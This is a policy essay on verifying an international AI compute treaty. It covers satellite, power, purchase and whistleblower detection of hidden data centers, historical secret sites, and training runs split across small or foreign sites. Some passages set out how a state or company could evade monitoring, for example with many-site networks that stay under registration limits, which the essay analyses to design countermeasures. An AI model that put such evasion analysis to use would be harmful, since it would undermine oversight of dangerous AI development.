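Analysts usually detect underground construction by its effects on the surface, such as tunnel entrances, ventilation shafts, new roads and heaps of excavated rock. Radar satellites can also measure the ground sinking by a few centimeters or less. In 2024 the Open Nuclear Network, a research group that Wasil and colleagues cite, used commercial images to find new tunneling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site.

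The amount of rock a state would have to excavate depends on the size of the cluster. Ten thousand H100s fill about 310 racks, which need roughly 1,000 square meters of floor, and perhaps as much again for power and cooling equipment. With a ceiling height of 5 meters, the hall would require excavating 10,000 cubic meters, or about 1,000 truckloads, because rock expands when broken up. A hall for 100,000 chips would take about 10,000 truckloads, which anyone watching the area would probably notice. But a state with disused mines or military tunnels may not have to dig.

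Tunnels also cause false alarms. In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. A US team visited in May 1999 and found an empty tunnel complex. Satellite images had shown large-scale digging but could not show what the tunnels were for.

### Intercepted messages and purchase records

Intercepted communications can reveal a site of any size. An electrician's careless phone call could expose a site with only 100 chips. Size doesn't guarantee detection, though, and a disciplined project might keep 100,000 chips secret. Intelligence services can also break into the computers of a power company, a server supplier or a ministry and look for an inventory. Training may produce no signals to intercept, because it doesn't need an internet connection. Staff can carry the data in and the finished model out on drives.

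*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists national intelligence as one of six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. A state may be able to use it without anyone's permission, but its effectiveness is unclear and third parties have difficulty checking the results. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI computing, which suggests it does not consider the existing ones sufficient.

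Wasil and colleagues propose that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and compare them with customs data. Ten thousand H100s cost about $310 million, so even a project divided among several front companies would involve large payments. Bank and customs records are most useful when the buyer needs foreign suppliers for chips, transformers or cooling equipment. A government that uses a secret military budget to buy from its own state-owned companies may leave no record at a foreign bank.

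C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, has already identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips in this way. The shipments went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy about 430 H100 chips at 2025 prices. That is a tiny share of the hundreds of thousands of chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers delivered.

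Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) mapped AI data centers in China and the organizations behind them. But locating a data center doesn't always reveal where its chips come from. The Decoder reports that local authorities advertise free electricity quotas and subsidies for a government-backed data center complex planned near the Gobi Desert in Xinjiang, yet Bloomberg reporters found no direct evidence of centralized purchasing of its chips.

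Cankaya (2024) argues in *Are you secretly training AI?* that a state might hide any one of these signs but would struggle to hide them all at a large site. This is plausible, but the paper is theoretical and does not test the idea on a hidden site.

### People who know about the site

A human source can supply what images lack, namely the purpose of a building. Researchers disagree about how much to expect from insiders. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more cautious, because success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. A simple formula shows why the number matters so much. If each of n people has a chance p of revealing the secret in a given year, the chance that at least one does so within t years is:

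1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

Suppose each person has a 0.1 percent chance, p, of leaking the secret in a given year. With 500 people, the chance of a leak is 39 percent in the first year and 92 percent within five years. With 20 people, it is 2 percent in the first year and 10 percent within five. Nobody has measured p for a secret AI project, and it would be much lower in a country that punishes the families of defectors. These figures also depend on each person deciding independently, but colleagues who trust each other may all stay silent.

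Intelligence services can also look for hidden data centers by tracking AI experts. MIRI estimates that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably a few hundred are critical to progress. If several of them left their jobs and stopped publishing, other governments would want to know why. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov used similar evidence in 1942. He noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Tracking experts would work less well against a hidden project that only repeated known training methods, because the project could rely on less prominent engineers.

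Human sources can also lie. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States used his account in its case for war, and he later admitted that he had invented it. An insider who reports a hidden cluster should therefore provide something others can check, such as serial numbers, a floor plan or an electricity bill.

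### How a whistleblower could report abroad

An engineer at a secret state facility cannot safely report it to the local police. In both the United States and China, giving defense secrets to a foreign government can lead to life imprisonment. A treaty would have to create a legal way to report such facilities to someone outside the country and protect anyone who uses it.

Wasil and colleagues recommend secure anonymous channels, legal support and job protection for whistleblowers, along with international cooperation and financial rewards for verified information. They cite the reward program of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Three people who reported misconduct at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million after the bank paid $415 million to settle. A treaty body could pay rewards too, but an informant in an authoritarian state would probably care more about getting their family out of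 the country.

People need to be able to use the reporting channel from a country that blocks websites and monitors phones. It could include offices in several states, a postal address and staff at international conferences. The treaty body should also limit who can read a report. The MIRI draft would share reports unfiltered, so a Chinese engineer's report would go to Beijing. Removing the engineer's name would give little protection if only a dozen people knew the details.

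Informants may not get asylum. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons such as political opinion, but a government could say it was only prosecuting someone for revealing secrets. An embassy is not a dependable refuge either. In a 1950 case between Colombia and Peru, the International Court of Justice found that Colombia could not decide on its own that a man sheltering in its embassy qualified for asylum. A compute treaty could require its parties to admit informants with credible evidence, along with their close relatives, and to refuse to extradite them for reporting.

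Informants can still be in danger after they leave the country. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's secret nuclear site at Dimona, gave photographs of it to the *Sunday Times* in London. Israeli agents lured him to Rome, seized him and took him to Israel, where he spent 18 years in prison. Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he had no treaty body to report to.

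Each state party should change its law so that no contract, company policy or secrecy rule can forbid anyone from reporting a violation to the treaty body. The exception could cover only the facts needed to identify the site and the computing run, so that it doesn't permit people to publish military plans. States would still resist applying it to intelligence agencies.

Current AI whistleblower laws cover much less. California's SB 53 protects certain employees responsible for managing safety risks at companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the treaty ceiling. It also bars contracts that stop them from making protected reports. But it covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not reports to a foreign government or a treaty body.

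The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act, and the European Commission has opened an anonymous reporting channel. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it would exclude many secret state projects. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would protect reports to American authorities and bar employers from making staff waive those rights. It has no provision for reports to an international body.

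Some insiders will want to talk but be unable to reach any reporting channel. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, where a person who talks doesn't stand out from colleagues. Interviews can still fail when people fear their own government. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to take Iraqis and their families abroad for interviews, but the inspectors left Iraq in March 2003 without having interviewed anyone abroad. Interviews would start with staff at declared companies, chip plants and construction firms, because inspectors would have no list of the people working at a hidden site.

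### Rules against interference and concealment

Arms control treaties have long protected satellites and other remote monitoring. Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from interfering with each other's national technical means. It also banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification by those means. The MIRI draft also forbids such interference. Wasil and colleagues note that states can use remote sensing without an agreement, but that commitments like those in the START treaties would make it more effective.

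A ban on interference with monitoring would clearly cover blinding a satellite with a laser or jamming its signals. It would probably not legalize espionage on the ground, because the ABM Treaty protected only monitoring consistent with general principles of international law. A host state could still arrest a foreign agent who placed a sensor on a power line.

Concealment is harder to define for data centers than for missiles. The ABM Treaty's ban on deliberate concealment did not require either side to change its current construction practices. Data centers have always been indoors, so a similar rule would not treat housing them in buildings as concealment. START I prohibited the two sides from encrypting the data that missiles sent back during test flights, but a similar ban for data centers would go too far because their traffic includes medical records and bank transfers.

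A compute treaty could instead list specific prohibited acts, such as covering cooling equipment to hide it from above, sending waste heat into a river without declaring it, or filing a false description of a building's purpose. It could also require owners to declare every underground data center in advance. START I also went beyond a ban by requiring each party, on request, to display its mobile missile launchers in plain view and open the roofs of their shelters so that the other side's satellites could count the launchers.

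The main benefit of these rules is that they make concealment itself a violation. A government that built a false roof over cooling units would break the treaty even if nobody could prove what was inside. The rules would do little to deter a state already willing to risk the larger violation of carrying out prohibited AI computing.

### How likely detection is

Scher and colleagues judge that a cluster of 100,000 chips in another country would be easy to find and that one of 10,000 could probably be found. They consider it unclear whether a cluster of 1,000 could be found, and think one of fewer than 100 would be difficult to find. They would combine intelligence work with supply-chain records, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers.

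The power and cost figures suggest roughly how well each tool would work when a state is trying to hide the site. A rating of "good" means the tool has a good chance of giving searchers a reason to look more closely, which is much less than proof.

| Tool | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-light images | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Thermal images | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor |
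| Electricity supply | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Signs of new tunnels | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Intercepted communications | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Purchase and payment records | Good | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Human sources | Good | Good | Fair | Poor |

The detection methods in the first four rows would often fail together, because building a data center inside a dam weakens all of them. Purchase records and human sources fail for other reasons, so they are especially valuable against a state that hides its data centers carefully.

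Several estimates of how many chips would escape all monitoring are now public, but they are guesses. A member of the MIRI team puts the number between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents and adds that nobody knows. The number should fall as the chips wear out, but MIRI has found no good estimates of how long that takes. The same team member thinks the remaining chips could be too few to be a major concern. However, 10,000 H100s running for a year could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, some 300 times the treaty's ceiling for a single run.

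The AI Futures Project produced more detailed estimates for AI 2040, which it also calls Plan A. Assuming that China begins diverting chips a year before an agreement and that both governments act competently, the project is 80 percent confident that China would end up with between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post from the project, gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later discovery. The number is large because the scenario assumes the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029. Chip makers had sold 20 million by the end of 2025, and the same percentages of that total would be 20,000 to 280,000.

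*Introducing Plan A*, which argues for the plan, says searchers could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that using the hidden 1.5 percent to build AI that rapidly improves itself would take more than ten years. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, say that about 99 percent of AI computing is in large data centers that states could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with open projects.

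This comparison works for Plan A because the plan lets supervised AI projects continue, so a hidden project would have to catch up with far larger legal ones. A treaty with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP has no such margin. In the branch of the scenario with a covert project, that project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is only a quarter of 1 percent of the world total but enough to reach the ceiling in 34 minutes.

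Other people, including Scher and Thiergart, expect detection to be harder. In the online discussion of AI 2040, one participant argued that the American and Chinese governments could both probably build covert projects with more computing and knowledge than outsiders have. If AI became efficient enough, each could run it without the other knowing. Another pointed out that a more powerful system would always give its owner an advantage, so both governments would have a reason to cheat. Even a participant who was not very worried about covert projects put the chance that espionage would uncover one at over 70 percent, which leaves up to a 30 percent chance that it would fail.

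The AI Futures Project says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. Its estimate also covers what China could acquire before the United States had "unambiguous" evidence. The US government might have strong suspicions well before then, so the figures would be lower for a treaty that allowed inspections on weaker evidence.

### How long past secrets lasted

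Four secret or disputed military and nuclear sites give some idea of how quickly governments find what another state is hiding. The starting dates are approximate.

| Site | Construction began | Exposure | Time | Source of the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran | 2000 or 2001 | August 2002 | 1 to 2 years | Iranian opposition group |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 or 2007 | September 2009 | 2 to 3 years | Western intelligence services |
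| Al-Kibar, Syria | About 2001 | March 2007 | About 6 years | Photographs from a Syrian official's computer |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, Soviet Union | About 1979 | Mid-1983 | About 4 years | American satellites |

The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, publicly revealed the Natanz uranium enrichment plant at a press conference in Washington. American intelligence had probably noticed the site earlier, and people still dispute where the group got its information. The plant's two underground halls covered more than 50,000 square meters. A hall for 10,000 H100s would need less than a twentieth of that area.

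Fordow was a smaller enrichment plant inside a mountain. Western governments had watched the tunneling for several years, but American officials said that until they learned more about the equipment going in, the site could have had several uses. In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about the plant, apparently after realizing that others knew. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France made it public four days later.

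The Syrian reactor at al-Kibar stayed secret longest, even though it stood above ground near the Euphrates. Its builders hid its resemblance to a North Korean reactor behind false walls and a false roof, and they ran the cooling pipes underground. American analysts had seen the building in satellite images but could not identify it. In March 2007 Israeli agents copied photographs of the interior from the computer of a Syrian nuclear official visiting Vienna. Israel bombed the site that September, and the United States made its evidence public in April 2008. The IAEA concluded only in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor.

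American satellites took about four years to find the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, though it was easy to see in images of the right part of Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, and this one was far inland. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space and did not admit the violation until 1989.

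These cases support both optimists and skeptics. Outsiders found all four sites before they were operating, but satellite images alone were enough only for the radar, whose location and shape were themselves evidence of a violation. For the three nuclear sites, someone had to explain what the building was for, and a data center would pose the same problem. The list also leaves out secrets that lasted longer, such as the large uranium enrichment program that inspectors discovered in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, which Western intelligence had mostly missed.

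Satellites now take pictures much more often. In June 2021, researchers in California announced that they had used commercial satellite images to find 119 probable missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert, little more than a year after work began. A hidden data center would probably be harder to spot, because it needs only one building, while the silos formed a regular grid across hundreds of square kilometers.

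Even with that improvement, detection may come too late. A nuclear plant takes years to build and more time to produce enough material for a bomb, so detecting it after two years could still leave time to act. The company xAI says it built the first version of its Colossus data center, with 100,000 H100s, in 122 days in 2024. Such a cluster could cross the treaty's ceiling within three hours of starting up, and a state that moved servers into an existing building could be ready even sooner. To stop the first prohibited run, foreign governments would probably have to learn of the project from purchases or people before the chips were installed, though later detection could still stop the next run.

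## Operations split across small sites or run from abroad

An operator can spread a prohibited training run over many small clusters joined by ordinary internet connections, which leaves no single large site to find. An operator can also rent chips in another country and control them from home. Either way, the evidence is split between buildings or countries.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish distributed training, in which a developer uses several clusters, from decentralised training, in which a community of contributors pools its chips. Policy debates often confuse the two. They warn that both could make it easier to divide computing so that each part stays below a reporting threshold ("compute structuring"), much as money launderers divide bank deposits.

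### Communication between sites

Chips that train one model have to keep combining what they have learned. In the simplest method, every site holds a full copy of the model and exchanges corrections to all its parameters after each batch of data. The time this takes is roughly:

exchange time = 2 × parameters × bits per parameter / connection speed

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies this to a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, and a typical consumer upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each exchange would take about 8 days, and the run would need about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years.

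Researchers have found ways to send much less data. In DiLoCo, a method developed at Google, each site trains alone for many steps before it exchanges anything. Later methods also compress what the sites send. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) had sites exchange corrections only every 30 steps and compressed the corrections by a factor of 146. Together, these two reductions would in theory cut the 5,000 years to a little over one.

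Splitting training across sites wastes computing because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute, and that 10,000 sites might need six times as much compute as a single data center.

Large companies already split training runs between big data centers for commercial reasons. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters on about 3,000 chips in two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, at more than 96 percent of the speed it got from a single data center. According to Lockwood, Google trained its Gemini models across several sites, which is called *multicluster training*. These sites are large enough for a state to find by the usual means, but an inspector at one of them would see only part of the run.

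Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) goes further, with a method that lets the other sites carry on when one fails. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, with no loss of quality on standard tests. Those links are much slower than the 25 gigabits per second at which the MIRI draft treats separate chips as one cluster. The draft would still cover such a network, because it also counts chips that work together on a job, but an inspector would have to prove that they do.

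### The largest published runs

The table lists the main publicly described training runs that developers have carried out over the internet. Where a developer gives no total for compute, the figure comes from a standard rule, 6 × parameters × tokens. Tokens are the word fragments in the training data.

| Run | Hardware | Parameters | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Open to anyone with at least eight B200 chips | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
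| Consilience | Approved participants | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 sites with 112 H100s in total | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Pluralis-8B | Open to the public | 8 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| Orion-100B | 48 single chips in five American data centers | 100 billion | 7 × 10^20 |

A model's parameter count is a poor guide to how much compute its training run used. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls the project the largest distributed training run over the open internet, and its model does have the most parameters. But Macrocosmos, the company behind it, stopped the run after about two days because of the cost. At the speed it reached, the network would have needed about six years to perform 10^24 FLOP.

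Covenant-72B used about half of the 10^24 FLOP that both treaty drafts allow. Lidin and colleagues found that it roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, so it was far from the frontier. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training runs over the internet used about a thousand times less compute than the largest conventional runs. Their compute had grown by a factor of about 20 a year since 2020, against 5 for the frontier, but Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade. They could reach the treaty ceiling much sooner, because that would take only one doubling of Covenant-72B's compute.

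Still, nobody has publicly shown a run of that size on sites small enough to go unregistered. Eight B200s have the computing capacity of about 18 H100s, so every participant in the Covenant run would have had its own covered cluster. INTELLECT-1 used sites with eight H100s each, but that run was an eighth of the size.

Runs that recruit strangers are also easy to watch. *Agora* (2026) describes how Pluralis Research opened its 40-day run to the public in May and June 2026, so an official could have joined it. Volunteers can supply a lot of computing, though. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, was fast enough to perform 10^24 operations in less than five days. A treaty should therefore specify who has to seek approval for a volunteer run, presumably its coordinator.

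### MIRI's simulation of a hidden network

The most detailed study of secret distributed training is MIRI's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026). It simulates a well-funded developer whose sites each stay within the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The sites have ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second, and the authorities are looking for them.

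The model multiplies the total number of operations the chips perform by an efficiency factor between 0 and 1. This factor covers the losses from infrequent exchanges, compression and averaging many diverging copies. Averaging usually causes the largest loss. A second factor accounts for AI models that are too small for the amount of training they get, which happens because a small site can't hold a large model in memory.

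Rahman puts the developer's longest worthwhile run at about two years. Beyond that, someone who starts later with better chips, algorithms and funding would overtake it. The limit in years is 1 / (gH + gS + gI), where the terms are the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At today's rates, the limit is 4.5 months. Rahman assumes that under a treaty the three would grow by 6, 50 and 3 percent a year, which gives 740 days. Slowing progress therefore also makes long, slow violations worthwhile.

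The next table lists the cheapest networks that the simulation found under the old definition of a covered cluster. The last column is a rough maximum. It assumes 16 H100-equivalents at every site and compares the network's total with the 20 million that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025.

| FLOP after distribution losses | Sites | Hardware cost | Quality equals a well-proportioned single-site run of | Share of chips sold |
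|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 | 0.0002 percent |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 | 0.003 percent |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.4 percent |

A single cluster of 16 H100s could reach the ceiling in two years, which makes the first row less alarming. The second row matters most for a monitor, because a network of 34 sites could exceed the ceiling tenfold with a tiny share of the world's chips. The third row would require a huge industrial project, and a normal data center could match the resulting model with a fifth of the compute.

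These figures rely heavily on extrapolation. Rahman fitted the efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extended them by up to 300 times in model size and 250 times in the number of copies. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough good training data and that no site is late with its results. Rahman considers it a robust finding that distributed runs can cross the legal thresholds, but is much less sure of the numbers above 10^26 FLOP. The Covenant run, which came out after Rahman had built the simulator, did somewhat better than Rahman had assumed.

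### The memory limit and other countermeasures

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) changed the definition of a covered cluster in the MIRI draft. The old definition counted only processing speed, but some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay under the limit and still hold a very large model. The paper added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Under the revised draft, a set of chips above either limit has to be registered.

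According to Rahman, the new limit cuts the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. An evader would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50 percent more. MIRI had announced a month earlier that the cost would nearly double. Neither increase alone would stop a company ready to spend $31 million on breaking the law. The extra sites matter more, because each one needs a building, a delivery and someone to maintain it.

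Rahman rates the other countermeasures as follows.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
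| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

Internet monitoring scores badly because most traffic is encrypted and each site needs less than 40 megabits per second, which an average American home connection can carry. *The Closing Window* (2026) is slightly more optimistic and suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns. It also says that a competent adversary might defeat this, in which case detection would fall to intelligence agencies.

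The high rating for a chip registry depends on how complete it is. Even if only 0.1 percent of chips were missing from the registry, they would be enough for dozens of 34-site networks. A registry is more likely to expose the largest network, which would need about 75,000 H100-equivalents.

MIRI also relies heavily on whistleblowers, arguing in its announcement that technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites and that some of them would surely talk. But the largest network in Rahman's main results has fewer than 5,000 sites, and a small, loyal crew could maintain a network of 34. Whistleblowers are therefore a strong defense against a run of 10^26 FLOP but a much weaker one against a run of 10^25.

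A site with 15 H100s is legal on its own, so inspectors who find one need evidence that links it to others, such as a shared buyer, the same remote administrator or a record of regular exchanges. Copies of the same unfinished model at two sites would be close to proof of a link. Newer training methods can survive the loss of a site, so shutting one down would do little to stop the operation and would warn the other sites. Rahman therefore recommends coordinated inspections of all suspected sites.

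### The dispute over 16 chips

Critics of the MIRI draft think that a limit of 16 chips is too strict. One reader calculated that 16 H100s, working in 16-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilization, would take almost 2,000 years to perform the 5 × 10^26 operations of the largest current runs. Those runs haven't caused a catastrophe, the reader argued, so a treaty only has to keep small clusters well short of them. Even if algorithms became ten times more efficient, 64 H100s would still need about 50 years to match those runs, so the limit could be 64.

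A member of the MIRI team replied that the two sides were using different targets. The treaty's ceiling is 10^24 FLOP, 1/500 of the computing used by the runs in the calculation. The MIRI team also assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed of each chip. With the lower ceiling and faster arithmetic, 64 H100s would cross the ceiling in about six months.

The reply is correct, but it shifts the argument to where the ceiling should be. Anyone who thinks 10^24 FLOP is needlessly low will think the same of 16 chips. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leans toward a lower limit. It calls eight chips clearly safe, and the treaty text on the book's website says that 16, though twice that number, is probably still safe for some time.

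A limit of 64 would spare many universities and small companies. It would also spare the owner of a single modern server, since a standard machine with eight B200s exceeds both the speed and memory limits of the stricter rule. But a hidden network would need only about a quarter as many sites, and the number of sites is what exposes it. The stricter limit is better for a treaty that keeps the 10^24 ceiling, if the authority can handle the number of small owners.

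### How better algorithms wear the limit down

Any threshold the parties choose will protect them less each year as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* points out that compute thresholds work only while dangerous models need large clusters and models below the threshold stay harmless. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, about 5 chips will be able to do in one year what 16 do now, and about 2 will in two years. Rahman assumes a yearly factor of only 1.5 under a treaty, because the MIRI draft restricts research on algorithms.

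| Years after the start | Chips matching 16 today, at 3× a year | At 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 2.1 |

The factor of three comes from a rough 2024 estimate for language models by Ho and colleagues. They estimated that the required compute halves every 5 to 14 months, which means it falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 per year. In 2025 Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most past gains depend on scale, so small models have improved far more slowly than the average suggests. If they are right, the first column overstates how quickly a 16-chip cluster becomes dangerous. Their result is less reassuring about a network of small sites that trains one large model.

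The figure of 1.5 is an assumption too. Rahman chose it after corresponding with the team that wrote the MIRI draft. The team wants to stop algorithmic progress but can realistically expect only to slow it, because researchers can test many ideas on a few chips and a state can't easily tell such experiments from permitted work.

The head of the treaty body could respond by lowering the limit at once, though only temporarily, as with the compute ceiling. But a limit of 5 chips would cover most servers built for AI, and with a limit of 1, the cluster register would have to list everyone who owns an AI chip. *The Closing Window* warns that each reduction makes tracking harder and more intrusive. The limit would reach a single chip after two and a half years at the faster rate, and after almost seven at the slower rate.

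### A company, an engineer and chips in three countries

Renting chips abroad is routine. CNCF's *Breaking the single datacenter assumption* (2026) describes a test system with Nvidia chips in Quebec and AMD chips in Atlanta, managed from servers in Frankfurt. In June 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained AI models on about 300 rented servers. With eight H100s in each, those servers could have performed 10^24 operations in about five days.

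Suppose a company in state A rents 1,000 H100s in state C for twelve days, just long enough for a prohibited run. An engineer who lives in state B starts and monitors the job. The company has told the cloud provider that it is only running finished models for customers. All three states have joined the treaty.

| State | Evidence within its reach | What it probably can't see |
|---|---|---|
| A, the company's home | Contracts, payments, staff, internal plans | What the chips are computing |
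| B, where the engineer lives | The engineer's devices, messages and testimony | The company's plans, the size of the rented cluster |
| C, where the chips are | Serial numbers, billed chip-hours, power readings | Who really controls the customer, and why it wants the chips |

State C has the strongest evidence and is the only state that can switch the chips off. Under the MIRI draft, it must also register the cluster, but a large cloud provider will already have registered it, so the register shows nothing wrong. State A could order the company to stop. State B can question the engineer, who may be the only person outside the company able to explain the job.

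Miotti's Article VIII would require any of the three states to report once it suspected noncompliance. Article II(5) would apply only if the system counted as "highly dangerous". Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, state A would have to report the run if it discovered it, for example through the company's accountant. The same clause would require state A to halt the run, which it could do only by pressuring the company.

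The most likely failure is that nobody has enough to report. A bank in state A sees a payment of perhaps $700,000 to a cloud provider, state B sees nothing unusual about an engineer who works remotely, and the provider in state C sees a large customer with a plausible explanation. None of these observations amounts to a discovery, and neither draft requires states to pass on partial information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a finding that distributed training is hard to detect when cloud providers don't share information, and national borders make sharing harder.

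A treaty could close much of this gap with a rule for cross-border rentals. Once a foreign customer passed a set number of chip-hours, the host state would send the customer's identity, declared purpose and chip-hours to the treaty body and the customer's home state. State A could then check whether the company had any customers to serve, and the treaty body could see if one company was renting in several countries.

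Approvals need the same treatment. If the company split the run equally between states C and D, each half would be 5 × 10^23 FLOP, below the ceiling but far above the 10^22 at which the MIRI draft requires approval. Either host could stop an unapproved half without knowing that the other half existed. If the company sought approval for both, the treaty body would have to recognize that they were parts of one run. It would have the training code for each and could compare them if it reviewed all declarations together.

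Prosecution is a separate question, because the people responsible may never have set foot in state C. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to extend its criminal law to prohibited acts that its nationals commit anywhere. That rule would cover the engineer, but it applies only to natural persons, so a compute treaty should also cover companies. The MIRI draft has a broader rule for banned research, which MIRI says forbids states and their people to fund, host, supervise, teach or equip such research anywhere. A compute treaty could apply the same wording to prohibited runs.

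The cloud provider may be based in yet another state. If an American company owns the data center in state C, American authorities can demand the company's records under a 2018 law that covers data held abroad. State C might object, but American companies hold most of the world's AI computing capacity, so the United States will often be able to get evidence about rentals in other countries.

### Chips in states outside the treaty

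A state that has not joined the treaty has no register, no inspectors and no duty to report. MIRI lists several ways such a state could weaken the agreement without building superintelligence itself. A party to the treaty could secretly move its own research there, experts could move there for better jobs, and local researchers could keep improving algorithms, which would make the limits less effective everywhere.

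MIRI mainly proposes keeping chips scarce outside the coalition. Parties would stop selling chips and chipmaking equipment to non-parties, whose existing chips would gradually break or become obsolete. Monitoring how the parties' own chips are used should also reveal whether someone in a non-party state is renting them. MIRI concludes that states without many chips could not train frontier models in a reasonable time. That may be true, but the treaty's ceiling is much lower than the frontier. A non-party that had bought 1,000 H100s before the embargo could exceed the ceiling in 12 days, and again every 12 days after that until the chips wore out.

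The reporting duties also work poorly for computing in states outside the treaty. A state that never joined cannot be in "noncompliance", so the part of Miotti's Article VIII about noncompliance would not apply to it, although the part about evidence of dangerous AI development would. Article IV of the MIRI draft names no territory and can be read to cover a run anywhere, but a party could not lawfully halt a run in a non-party state simply by ordering it to stop. A clearer text would require parties to report credible information about prohibited computing whether or not the state where it takes place has joined.

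Parties would still hold some of the evidence. Their companies sold the chips and may supply spare parts, and their citizens may work at the site. Under the MIRI draft, citizens who help with banned research abroad risk arrest, while those who expose a violation can ask for asylum. These rules can conflict because the people who know most about a foreign project will often have taken part in it. A party that wants their testimony would have to promise not to prosecute them.

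## Deciding whether a suspicion is strong enough to report

A government that looks for hidden clusters will seldom find proof. It will usually have a warm roof in a thermal image, a large order for electrical transformers or an engineer's story, and an analyst must decide whether that justifies a report. If governments report every hint, the treaty body will spend its time investigating bakeries and cryptocurrency mines, but waiting for proof could take longer than a prohibited run, which a cluster of 10,000 H100s can finish in little more than a day.

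Wasil and colleagues want verification to give "early and reliable" warnings, meaning that warnings would come before a state gains a meaningful advantage and that a violation would very probably be detected. This definition leaves out false alarms, which matter just as much when violations are rare.

### Why most flagged sites are innocent

Suppose a country has 1,000 candidate sites and one of them hides a cluster. A thermal sensor flags 90 percent of real clusters and 5 percent of innocent sites. It will flag about 50 of the 999 innocent sites and probably the guilty one, so the probability that a flagged site is guilty is:

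0.9 / (0.9 + 49.95) = 1.8 percent

The probability that a flagged site is guilty is far below the sensor's 90 percent because innocent sites vastly outnumber guilty ones. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so visiting all 51 flagged sites would take about two and a half years.

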